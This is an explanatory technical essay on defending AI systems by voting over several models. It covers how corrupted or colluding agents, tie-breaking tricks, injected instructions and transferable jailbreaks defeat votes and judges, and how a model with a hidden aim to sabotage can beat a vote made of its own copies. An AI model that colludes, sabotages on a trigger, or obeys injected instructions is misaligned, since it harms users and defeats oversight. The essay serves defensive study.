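Five different models may come from five suppliers, and the voting rule determines how many of them an attacker has to corrupt.

| Approvals needed | Corrupted voters needed to force approval | Corrupted voters needed to block everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

A stricter rule makes it harder for an attacker to force a harmful approval but easier to shut down the service. Only the majority rule prevents two corrupted voters from doing either.

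If voters communicate, an attacker can also target their messages. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) describes how one compromised agent can pass malicious instructions to others, which may then pass them on.

The step that compares or judges the answers can be easier to attack than the voters. If a single judge picks the winner, an attacker only has to fool that judge. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites experiments in which short phrases, found using small models, reliably raised the scores that much larger judges gave. An attacker can do even more damage through the software that controls the whole process. In *MADBench* (2026), Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested debates in which an orchestrator, itself a language model, gave the agents their task and wrote the final answer. When malicious instructions reached the orchestrator, the final answer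 was wrong on every question that the system had previously got right.

An attacker can also exploit the way a vote breaks ties. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), which studies groups with a corrupted majority, describes a vote with a fixed tie-breaking rule. Suppose there are four voters, and the software breaks ties by picking the answer that comes first in the alphabet. An attacker who knows this needs to corrupt only two voters instead of three. Abstaining on a tie removes that advantage, but then two corrupted voters can force a refusal.

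Some attackers want the aggregate to refuse. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked eight honest agents to agree on a number that one of them had started with, while one to four malicious agents tried to prevent it. The malicious agents rarely got the group to accept an invalid number, but they often prevented any agreement. Even in separate runs with no malicious agents, only 41.6% of groups reached a valid agreement, and mentioning that malicious agents might exist lowered the better model's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

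An attacker can force refusals even when software counts the votes and the models don't need to persuade each other. Kalai and colleagues point out that in consensus sampling, one malicious model can make the system abstain every time if the developer assumes that only one model is safe. If the developer can assume that a majority of the models are safe and that their outputs overlap, the abstention rate falls with each round regardless of what the other models do. Forced refusals are especially dangerous if the system responds by falling back on a single unchecked model, because the attacker can then bypass the vote.

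### Corrupting a minority of the voters

A majority vote can tolerate a corrupted minority, but each corrupted voter reduces the number of honest mistakes it can absorb. Suppose five voters each fail 1% of the time when honest, and corrupted voters always back the same bad output as any honest voter that fails. The majority fails about 0.001% of the time with no corrupted voters and 0.06% with one. With two, a single honest failure completes a bad majority, so the vote fails about 3% of the time, three times the rate of one honest voter. Picking one of these five voters at random would still be far worse, failing about 41% of the time.

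A stricter limit applies if the voters have no trusted party to count their votes and must agree by exchanging messages. Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it may do anything, including sending different messages to different participants. Kalai and colleagues cite the 1982 result by Lamport, Shostak and Pease that agreement is possible only if fewer than a third of the participants are Byzantine.

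An example with three participants shows why. Suppose A tells B to attack, while C reports that A said to retreat. Either A told them different things or C is lying, and B can't tell which. A fourth participant gives B another report of what A said, so B can follow the majority. In general, tolerating f Byzantine participants requires at least 3f + 1 participants in total.

Most aggregates avoid this problem because one program collects each vote once and announces one result. No voter can submit two different votes, so 2f + 1 voters are enough, but the result depends entirely on that program. Digital signatures can limit the problem without a central program, because a recipient can prove to the others what a participant sent. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes a leaderless design that uses signed messages. It assumes a known maximum delay and an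 honest majority both among the agents that answer and among those that evaluate the answers.

These guarantees only partly carry over to language models. The classical protocols assume that honest participants behave predictably, as *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out, but two honest language models may answer the same question differently. The protocols also assume a fixed limit on the number of corrupted participants. That number can grow if malicious instructions spread through messages or if several voters depend on one compromised supplier.

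### How much harm can one malicious agent do?

Many multi-agent systems give every answer to another model, which writes a combined one, instead of counting votes. A single malicious answer can then have far more influence than it would in a vote.

Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, tested a system in which six agents in two layers advise a seventh, which writes the answer. One deceptive agent reduced the system's win rate against a reference model from 49.2% to 37.9%, which eliminated the benefit of the other agents. In the worst case, on a reading test, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 44.3%, not much better than the 37.9% the final model scored alone. In this test, the final model couldn't see the text and each adviser saw only part of it, so the honest advisers couldn't check everything the deceptive one wrote. Defences partly inspired by the elections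 of the doge of Venice recovered most of the loss.

An attacker can exploit an aggregate that relies on self-reported confidence. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, put one malicious agent in a group of seven and had it always report complete confidence. With a method that relied on these reports, the agents' average accuracy on 30 commonsense questions fell from 69.0% to 14.3% as they exchanged answers. When each agent instead scored the answers it received, accuracy stayed at 69.5%.

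In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, Wang, Chen and Gong (2026) used groups of ten agents, two of them malicious. The malicious agents refined their answers by testing them on an imitation of the target system. Against five existing ways of combining answers, including summaries and confidence scores, these attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time. Attackers who did not know the combining rule, the model that applied it, or the honest agents' answers still spoiled 61% of final answers on news tasks that combined answers with a summary.

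Wang and colleagues' own rule, SecMAS, reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero, even for attacks designed against it. It resembles choosing a medoid, except that it ignores the answers furthest from each candidate. With m agents, of which at most f are malicious, it adds up each answer's similarity to its m − f − 2 nearest neighbours and returns the answer with the highest total. With ten agents, two of them malicious, each answer is scored against six neighbours, so even if the two malicious answers match perfectly, at least five of the neighbours used to score each one come from honest agents.

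The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. If every honest answer has a similarity above 1 − ε to the right answer, the chosen answer has a similarity above 1 − C²ε, where

C = 1 + 2√((m − f − 2) / (m − 2f − 1)).

For ten agents with two malicious, C² is about 10, so even if the honest answers have a similarity of at least 0.95, the guaranteed similarity for the chosen answer is only about 0.49. An answer that recommends mixing bleach with ammonia could easily be that similar to one that recommends mixing it with water. The rule protects against answers that stand out, so it depends on the embedding, like any other method of grouping by meaning.

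In Liu and colleagues' five-agent debates, an orchestrator weighed the agents' evidence instead of counting votes. With GPT-4o, one malicious agent turned 14.8% of right answers wrong, two colluding agents 17.0%, and three 28.3%. Three colluding agents out of five would have won a plain vote every time, so weighing the evidence helped a lot. Against a single malicious agent, though, a plain vote might have done better. With GPT-6 Astra, even three colluding agents turned only 3.3% of right answers wrong. These percentages are imprecise because they are consistent with samples of only 53 to 61 questions, and 3.3% is probably two answers out of 61.

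### Vote before talking

An attacker who controls one voter gains more if that voter can influence the rest. Even without an attacker, communication quickly removes disagreement. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), seven judges voted unanimously on 25% of candidate answers when they voted blind. After one round of reading one another's verdicts and reasons, they hardly ever disagreed. Replacing one judge's vote with a reliable outside check could then seldom change the result. In *POIROT* (2026), agents voted on which of them had caused a failure. Across nine combinations of model and benchmark, 0–39% of votes were unanimous when the agents voted separately, and 30–79% were unanimous after they had read one another's self-assessments. In one set of tests, many agents mentioned the same innocent component, and the group then often blamed it instead of the one that had caused the failure.

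Liu and colleagues found less conformity. At most 3.26% of honest agents that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one. But bad actions spread more easily than wrong answers. In one test, agents were asked to update an address, but an attacker had planted an instruction that led them to an unrelated bill. An agent working alone read the bill but only updated the address. In a group of five, two agents at first recommended paying the bill. After the debate, all five did, and the system made the payment.

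Separate votes aren't always safer than discussion. In the three-agent debates in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), voting was safer when a minority of agents had read false information, but less safe when a majority had. When all of them had read it, neither method restored accuracy to that of a single agent that hadn't.

A system can isolate voters from one another's sources as well as from one another's messages. RobustRAG, a method that Xiang, Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, has a language model answer separately from each retrieved document and then combines the answers. If an attacker plants one false document among ten, it can affect only one of the ten answers. A model that reads all ten together might follow instructions in the false one and ignore the rest. Isolation fails if most of the documents repeat the same falsehood, and it works poorly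 for questions that require combining information from several documents. The reading test by Wolf and colleagues shows the danger of splitting up information that the voters need in order to check one another.

The system that combines the answers also needs some independent access to the facts. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) tested a chain in which an attacker misled a worker agent, which then reported to an aggregator that saw neither the attack nor the source. Five different aggregators repeated the error 94.7% to 98.0% of the time. With an honest worker, they made no errors in 780 trials. The paper tested a chain rather than a vote, but five voters that all read the same worker's report would be just as exposed.

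### An input that fools every voter

An ordinary user can defeat an aggregate without corrupting any of its voters if they can write one input that works on all of them. When Liu and colleagues gave a jailbreak to all five agents in a debate, it succeeded 88% as often as against a single agent. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, found that attacks on judge models transferred from one open model to another up to 62.6% of the time.

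Voting can still help if the voters have different weaknesses. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025) tested committees of judges against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a model processes. The strongest attack succeeded 26.8% of the time against committees of five different models and 19.3% against committees of seven. The paper compares the 19.3% with 73.8% for the most vulnerable judge on its own.

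The number of votes can't explain that improvement. If seven judges each fell for the attack 73.8% of the time, independently, a majority would fall for it about 92% of the time. The committee did better because it included judges that were harder to fool, as Maloyan also concludes. A developer would want to know whether the committee also does better than its best judge alone, which a comparison with the weakest judge doesn't show. A success rate of 19.3% is also high if the attacker can try again, since at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 88% of the time.

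Maloyan proves that an attacker can't change the majority verdict of an odd number k of voters on an input x if at least (k + 1)/2 of them give the same verdict on x and keep it under every modification the attacker is allowed to make. The one-line proof is that those voters form a majority whatever the rest do.

If only two of five voters are robust, the attacker may be able to change the other three votes. If three are robust but disagree, the other two can decide the result. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the verdict is right, so a robust majority can agree on a wrong answer. It covers only modifications that the voters are known to resist. Maloyan's related bound on vulnerability assumes small changes, such as a few altered characters, and excludes prompt injections and jailbreaks, which can add whole paragraphs.

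The converse of the theorem is false. Three voters can each have a weakness and still form a robust majority, as long as no single modification fools two of them. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) applies this idea to groups of models that may reject an input. Under its unanimity rule, an attack succeeds only if one modified input makes every model give the same wrong answer. If an attacker fools just one model, the group rejects the input. This counts as a success for the defence under that definition, but a rejection is enough for an attacker who wants to shut the service down.

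### Backdoors and jailbreaks

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, trained into a model, that a particular trigger sets off. Kalai and colleagues expect consensus sampling to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks. If the developer combines five models and assumes that three are safe, an attacker has to plant a backdoor with the same trigger in at least three. Models without the backdoor should treat the trigger as ordinary text and give the harmful output almost no probability.

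A jailbreak exploits weaknesses that many models already have, so the attacker doesn't need access to any model's training. Kalai and colleagues' safety bound is the risk of the safest models on the given prompt, multiplied by the number of sampling rounds. If a jailbreak works 30% of the time even on the safest models, the bound after four rounds is 120%, so it provides no guarantee.

The advantage against backdoors depends on the models having separate origins. If several developers download the same poisoned training data, it could plant the same backdoor in all their models, and the attacker would need to succeed only once.

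### Adding noise before the vote

Randomised smoothing uses a vote to defend a single model. Attackers can make an image classifier fail with changes to the pixels that people can't see. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed a defence that adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common result. Two images that differ only slightly produce almost the same range of noisy copies, so the vote shares can't differ much either. If the leading class has probability p_A under noise with standard deviation σ, no change to the image smaller than

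σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A)

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and the size of a change is its straight-line distance over all pixels. For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 99%, that distance is about 1.16. The voters are copies of one model, but they see different inputs, and this is why the vote can overcome a flaw that resampling the original image would repeat every time.

SmoothLLM, which Robey, Wong and colleagues proposed in 2023, applies the idea to jailbreaks. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and returns a response that agrees with the majority on whether to comply. It worked very well against an early type of jailbreak that added a string of apparent gibberish to the end of the request, because changing a few characters in the string usually broke it. Jailbreaks that still work after a few characters change don't have this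 weakness. In 2024, Zheng, Pang and colleagues reported that jailbreaks built from a few example conversations succeeded more than 80% of the time against SmoothLLM on two Llama models.

The guarantee for images doesn't have a good counterpart for text. A limit on the size of the change makes sense for images because the attacker wants the picture to look the same, but someone writing a jailbreak can write the whole prompt from scratch.

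### Trying until it works

An attacker whose input succeeds 1% of the time needs 100 attempts on average. A majority vote of three samples cuts the success rate to about 0.03%, which raises the average to about 3,400 attempts. The defender generates three times as many samples, while the attacker needs 34 times as many attempts. The extra sampling is worthwhile if the service limits how often people can try or bans users after repeated attempts. Without such limits, a program that makes 1,000 attempts an hour would succeed in a few hours.

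Attackers can also use their attempts to look for a better input. The most dangerous rewording that Angell and colleagues found for one model succeeded 19% of the time, and at that rate the three-way vote still lets through about one attempt in 11. Once an input succeeds more than half the time, the attack is more likely to succeed against the vote than against a single sample.

Reporting how the voters split makes this search easier, because it shows the attacker which inputs came close to succeeding. Keeping the votes secret hides this information. Storing each decision and reusing it when the same input returns would make exact repeats useless, but the attacker could still reword the input.

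### When the model itself is the adversary

The attacker may also be the model itself. Suppose training has given a model an unwanted aim, such as sabotaging certain work, and the ability to hide it. Five copies of that model would all have the same aim, because they share the same training. This violates the assumption in Christiano's scheme for combining agents that each agent has a small, independent chance of being malicious.

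A model that sabotages very few tasks can still defeat a majority vote if the sabotage depends on something in the task, such as a date or a customer's name. All the copies then sabotage the same tasks, and the vote stops none of it. They can do this without exchanging messages because they have the same weights and receive the same input, so isolating them from one another would not prevent it. If each copy instead sabotaged tasks at random, two out of three would rarely sabotage the same one, and the vote would stop nearly all the sabotage.

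The closest thing to a measurement comes from Liu and colleagues, although they instructed their agents to collude. Three agents that supported the same wrong answer changed 28.3% of right answers, compared with 11.3% when three agents each chose their own wrong answer. In open discussion, colluding agents can also endorse one another's views and pressure the rest to conform, a tactic that *GroupGuard* (2026) calls false consensus.

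Using copies of the suspect model as judges has the same flaw, since a copy that would commit the sabotage may also approve it. Adding a model from another developer helps if that model doesn't share the suspect model's aim and has a veto or enough votes to block the output. It also has to recognise the sabotage, which may be hard if it is the weaker model. Consensus sampling doesn't require a model to recognise sabotage, because it compares the probabilities that the models assign to outputs. But it still needs enough safe models, and adding copies of the suspect model doesn't increase their number.

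## What does aggregation cost, and how can its benefit be tested?

Voting over five samples from the same model can take less than five times the compute of one sample, because the model can process the input once and reuse that work for every sample. If processing the input takes 80% of the compute for a single call, five samples take 1.8 times as much compute as one. Five different models can't share this work, because each has to process the input separately.

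Samples can also run in parallel. KeyStone generated up to 16 robot movements this way in nearly the same time as one. But language models take longer over some answers than others, and a system that needs every vote is as slow as its slowest call. If one call in 20 takes more than ten seconds, at least one of five will do so 23% of the time. Three or more will be that slow only about 0.1% of the time, so stopping once three votes agree avoids most of the delay.

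Refusals can easily cost more than the model calls. If a strict rule sends an extra 1% of harmless actions to a person who spends $5 worth of time on each, it adds 5 cents to the average cost of a harmless action.

Voting also discards good answers that few samples gave. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026), in *Best-of-∞*, had the open model GPT-OSS-20B answer problems from a 2025 American mathematics competition five times each. At least one of the five answers was right 91.0% of the time, but the majority vote was right only 85.4% of the time. Voting was still much better than picking an answer at random (76.3%), and better than having a language model choose (82.9% at best). If a program can check the answers, for example by running code against tests, it can select a right answer that would lose the vote.

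### Voting only where it matters

An agent may take 200 steps to finish a task, of which only three are irreversible, such as sending a payment. Taking five votes at every step would require 1,000 calls. Taking five votes only at the three irreversible steps would require 212, which is 6% more than the 200 calls needed without voting.

The developer then needs a reliable list of irreversible actions, and ordinary software should check each action against it. If the agent decided when to call a vote, it would skip the vote whenever it mistook a dangerous action for a harmless one. Some actions are also irreversible only in combination, as when a backup is deleted and the original is later lost or damaged.

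### Stopping once the leader is clear

A majority vote of five can stop as soon as three samples agree, because the other two can't change the result. If each sample fails 1% of the time, this takes 3.03 samples on average. But the samples then have to run at least partly in sequence, which is slower than running all five in parallel.

Larger votes can save more if the developer accepts a small risk of stopping too soon. After each sample, Komiyama and colleagues' method uses the counts so far to calculate how strong the evidence is that the leading answer is the model's most probable one, leaving some probability for answers that haven't appeared yet. Sampling stops when the evidence passes a threshold or when it reaches 100 samples. On a set of competition maths problems, the method matched the accuracy of a fixed ten samples with about three on average, and that of a fixed 100 with about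 ten. The saving in generated text was smaller, because the method mostly stops early on easy problems, which tend to have short answers.

Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, also use the model's record on similar questions. With two possible answers, their rule is the one that solved the million-step Towers of Hanoi, which is to sample until one answer has a large enough lead. The lead required is

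log((1 − δ) / δ) / log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)),

rounded up, where p₁ is the probability of the likelier answer and δ is the accepted chance of picking the other one. For a δ of one in 100,000, a lead of three votes is enough if p₁ is 99%, but it takes a lead of 29 if p₁ is 60%. Past questions help to show which situation is more likely.

The exact calculation is too slow when there are many possible answers, because it considers every way of matching the observed answers to the probabilities. Huang and colleagues count only the two leading answers and lump the rest together. They prove that when the probabilities are known, any extra samples this shortcut needs compared with the exact calculation become negligible as δ approaches zero. In a simulation with eight possible answers, the shortcut reached 99% confidence after 18 samples on average, while an earlier method that didn't use past data took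 44.

On real commonsense questions, the new method used about a quarter to a third fewer samples than the earlier method at 99% confidence. At 95% confidence it used over 80% fewer for two of the three models, but only because it stopped after one sample on every question. Those models repeated themselves so often that a single answer met the target. Without a vote, a catastrophic output with a probability of one in 10,000 would still have got through one time in 10,000.

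For safety, δ therefore has to be well below the failure rate the developer wants to reduce. Huang and colleagues' experiments can't show how many samples that would take in practice, because they drew from 40 recorded answers per question, which would rarely include a catastrophic output. Early stopping also saves the most sampling when all the samples agree, even on a catastrophic output.

### Ten cents against ten million dollars

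Suppose one action in a million is catastrophic without a vote, and each catastrophe does $10 million of harm. The expected harm is then $10 per action. Suppose also that a majority vote of three adds 10 cents per action for the two extra calls, and that 10% of failures have a common cause that affects all three voters. The vote removes nearly all the independent failures but none of the shared ones, so it reduces the expected harm by about $9, to about $1 per action.

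At a failure rate of one in a billion, the expected harm is only 1 cent per action. The vote saves 0.9 cents and still costs 10, so it isn't worth it. In general, the net benefit per action is about

(1 − β) × p × H − c,

where β is the shared proportion of failures, p is the failure rate, H is the harm and c is the cost of the extra calls. With these numbers, the vote breaks even at a failure rate of about one in 90 million. Any cost from additional refusals goes into c.

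A vote can be well worth its cost and still leave the system too dangerous to use. At a million actions a day and a failure rate of one in a million, the system would cause a $10 million accident every day on average. The vote would cost $100,000 a day and prevent an average of $9 million a day in damage, but there would still be an accident every ten days, which is too often for anyone to run the system.

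As model calls get cheaper, voting becomes worthwhile at lower failure rates. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the price of reaching a given score on tests of maths, science and games falls about 13-fold a year. For example, the price of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. If the two extra calls became 13 times cheaper, they would cost 0.8 cents, and the vote would be barely worth it at a failure rate of one in a billion. The price decline slows to about 4.7-fold a year two years after models first reach a given score.

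That estimate tracks the price of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) instead tracks list prices per token across the market and adjusts them for capability. The adjusted price fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, but did not fall at all in the last six months. At a 40% annual decline, the extra calls would still cost 6 cents after a year. The unadjusted average list price rose slightly, so a developer who keeps switching to the latest models may save nothing. Zhu found no clear fall in the price per completed task, but the data were too limited to test Epoch AI's figure.

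### Other ways to spend the money

The developer could also spend the 10 cents on something other than a vote. The table uses a failure rate of one in a million, and the assumed effects are invented.

| Use of 10 cents per action | Assumed effect | Expected harm per action |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | $10 |
| A better model | fails one fifth as often | $2 |
| Two more votes | 10% of failures are shared | $1 |
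| A check of another kind | catches 95% of failures | $0.50 |
| Making the action reversible | 99% of failures are reversible, at $10,000 each | $0.11 |

The better model would have to fail less than a tenth as often to beat the vote, but it would also improve ordinary answers and need no voting software. The check can catch a failure that all the voters share, as long as it doesn't rely on the same faulty information. It could be a program that compares a prescribed dose with known limits, or a depth camera that detects an obstacle in a robot's path.

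Making an action reversible can be as simple as keeping a backup or holding a payment for a day. This works only if someone notices the failure in time, and it can't undo an injury or the leak of a secret.

The developer can also combine these measures. After the first vote of three, another two votes would save less than a hundredth of a cent per action, because nearly all the remaining failures are shared. If the independent check caught 95% of the shared failures too, adding it to the vote would reduce the expected harm from $1 to 5 cents. Cheaper AI also makes better models and AI-based checks cheaper, so it doesn't necessarily favour voting over them.

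### Three million clean trials

The calculation depends on p and β, which are very hard to measure when failures are rare. If a system fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in N independent trials is (1 − p)ᴺ, or about e^(−pN). This falls to 5% when pN is about 3. A tester who sees no failures in N trials can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/N, a result called the rule of three.

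Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes three million trials without a failure. At 5 cents a call, testing a three-vote aggregate that many times costs $450,000. In the example above, the vote should reduce the failure rate to one in ten million, which would take 30 million trials without a failure and $4.5 million to show. That amount is less than the harm from one accident, but far more than most developers spend on a test.

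A good system can also fail the test by chance. If its true failure rate is one in ten million, it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in three million trials. After one failure, the tester needs about 4.7 million trials in total to support the same claim.

The trials also have to resemble real use. Running 300 prompts 10,000 times each gives three million trials but reveals almost nothing about a failure that occurs on one prompt in 10,000. Real users may ask about different things, and attackers will look for inputs that the testers never tried. A human or automated judge also has to recognise the failures. If the judge misses a fifth of them, the tester needs 25% more clean trials.

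### Why testing each voter separately is not enough

Testing each voter separately and multiplying the failure rates doesn't avoid this problem, because it assumes that the voters fail independently. Butler and Finelli explained this in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Suppose three versions of a control program each fail on one input in a million, and a majority vote runs once a second. If the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in a trillion runs, and the system fails with a probability of about one in 100 million per hour. Without that assumption, the same test results are compatible with a failure probability anywhere from zero to about one in 100 per hour.

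To narrow that range, the tester has to measure how often the versions fail together. The system fails whenever two of its three versions do, so its failure rate is at least the joint failure rate of any pair. To show that the system fails less than once in a billion runs, the tester would have to show that both versions in each pair fail together less often than that, which takes about as much testing as the whole system would.

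A long test without joint failures can be misleading. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and joint failures happen once in ten million hours. A 100-year test would probably produce no joint failures. A tester who then assumed independence would estimate three system failures in ten billion hours, but the true rate would be more than 300 times higher.

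Language models have some advantages over the flight-control systems that Butler and Finelli had in mind. A flight-control system may process ten inputs a second, so even a tiny failure rate per input adds up quickly. An agent that takes one irreversible action a day, with a one-in-a-million chance of failure each time, would fail about once in 2,700 years. Testers can also run thousands of copies of a model at once, whereas Butler and Finelli assumed that cost would rarely allow more than ten test systems. They accepted that testing can establish very high reliability for a system that receives few inputs and is quick to test, but considered such systems outside the scope of their paper. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though doing so is probably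 not practical in every case.

### Forecasting from the worst queries

Extrapolation could reduce the number of trials. Jones and colleagues estimate p(x) for each of a few hundred test queries, convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p(x)), and look at the ten highest scores. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, suggests that these scores should rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. Extending the line forecasts the score of the worst query in a much larger set.

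For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a p(x) of 10⁻⁶, and the worst of 1,000 has a p(x) of 10⁻⁴. Ten times as many queries reduced the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line continues, each further tenfold increase reduces the remaining exponent by a third. The worst of 10,000 queries should have a p(x) of about 10⁻²·⁷, or one in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one in 60.

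Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest p(x) among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

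Most of these tests used the probability of one specific sentence, which software can calculate without sampling. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues instead sampled whole responses and searched them for keywords. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted that the worst query would produce the bad output more than half the time. Sampling takes a lot of compute, but importance sampling, which Angell and colleagues used for rare harmful replies, could reduce the amount needed.

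Jones and colleagues did not apply the method to aggregates, but it extends easily to repeated samples from one model. If the vote is on whether outputs are acceptable, and each sample fails with probability p(x), a majority of three fails with probability 3p(x)² − 2p(x)³. This rises with p(x), so the worst query for one sample is also the worst for the vote. In the example with 100,000 queries, a forecast of one in 60 for a single sample becomes about one in 1,200 for the vote. But the vote roughly squares any error in the forecast. If the true p(x) is ten times higher, the vote fails about one time in 13, about 90 times the forecast rate.

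The line can also show where voting stops helping. In the example, it predicts that about one query in 2.4 billion has a p(x) above one half, which is far beyond the range in which anyone has tested the method. Butler and Finelli's objection applies here too, because a model that fits at moderate failure rates may be wrong at extremely low ones.

When the aggregate combines different models, the tester needs each model's failure probability on the same queries. If the models sample independently, two models that each fail on a given query with probability 0.001 fail together with probability 0.000001. A few thousand samples from each model can therefore give a rough estimate of a joint failure rate that would take millions of paired runs to observe. The tester can combine the models' probabilities for each query, rank the queries by joint failure probability and extrapolate from the highest.

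Some failures would give no warning, however. A single hidden trigger phrase could raise p(x) from practically zero to one without a rising trend in the other queries. Jones and colleagues also assumed that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, but an attacker can easily violate that assumption.

### What a convincing test would record

A test of an aggregate should record every voter's output, not just the final one. If the final output is safe on 10,000 inputs, the tester can't tell whether safe votes outweighed unsafe ones or no voter failed. The tester should also rerun each input to estimate each voter's failure probability, starting with a few samples and adding more where failures appear. These estimates show which inputs are likely to make several voters fail.

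The tester should count catastrophic outputs separately from ordinary mistakes, since voters can share the two at very different rates. Even to show that voters share no more than 10% of catastrophic failures, as in the dollar example, the tester would need to observe about 30 such failures by single voters, none of them shared, by the rule of three. If three voters each fail catastrophically once in a million inputs, that would take about ten million inputs.

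Deliberately including difficult inputs in the test produces failures sooner, but the tester then has to weight the results by how often each type of input occurs in real use. Otherwise the test can show that the vote helps on difficult inputs, but not how much it reduces the overall failure rate.

A test of aggregation should run the same inputs through the aggregate, the best single model, and an alternative that costs as much to run as the aggregate, such as a stronger model with an independent check. It should report the share of harmless requests each system refused and what happened after those refusals. If people approve almost everything the aggregate sends them when it abstains, abstaining provides little protection.

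A separate test should involve attackers who know the voting rule, can try repeatedly, and control one voter in some runs. It should report the number of attempts per success. The attackers should also try to make the aggregate refuse everything.

The results apply only to the models, prompts and voting rule tested. If a supplier updates one of the models, its failure rate can change, and so can the overlap between its failures and those of the other models, so the developer needs to repeat at least part of the test. In the meantime, recording split votes after release helps because a sudden rise in disagreement suggests that something has changed. However, a new failure shared by all the models would not appear in that record.
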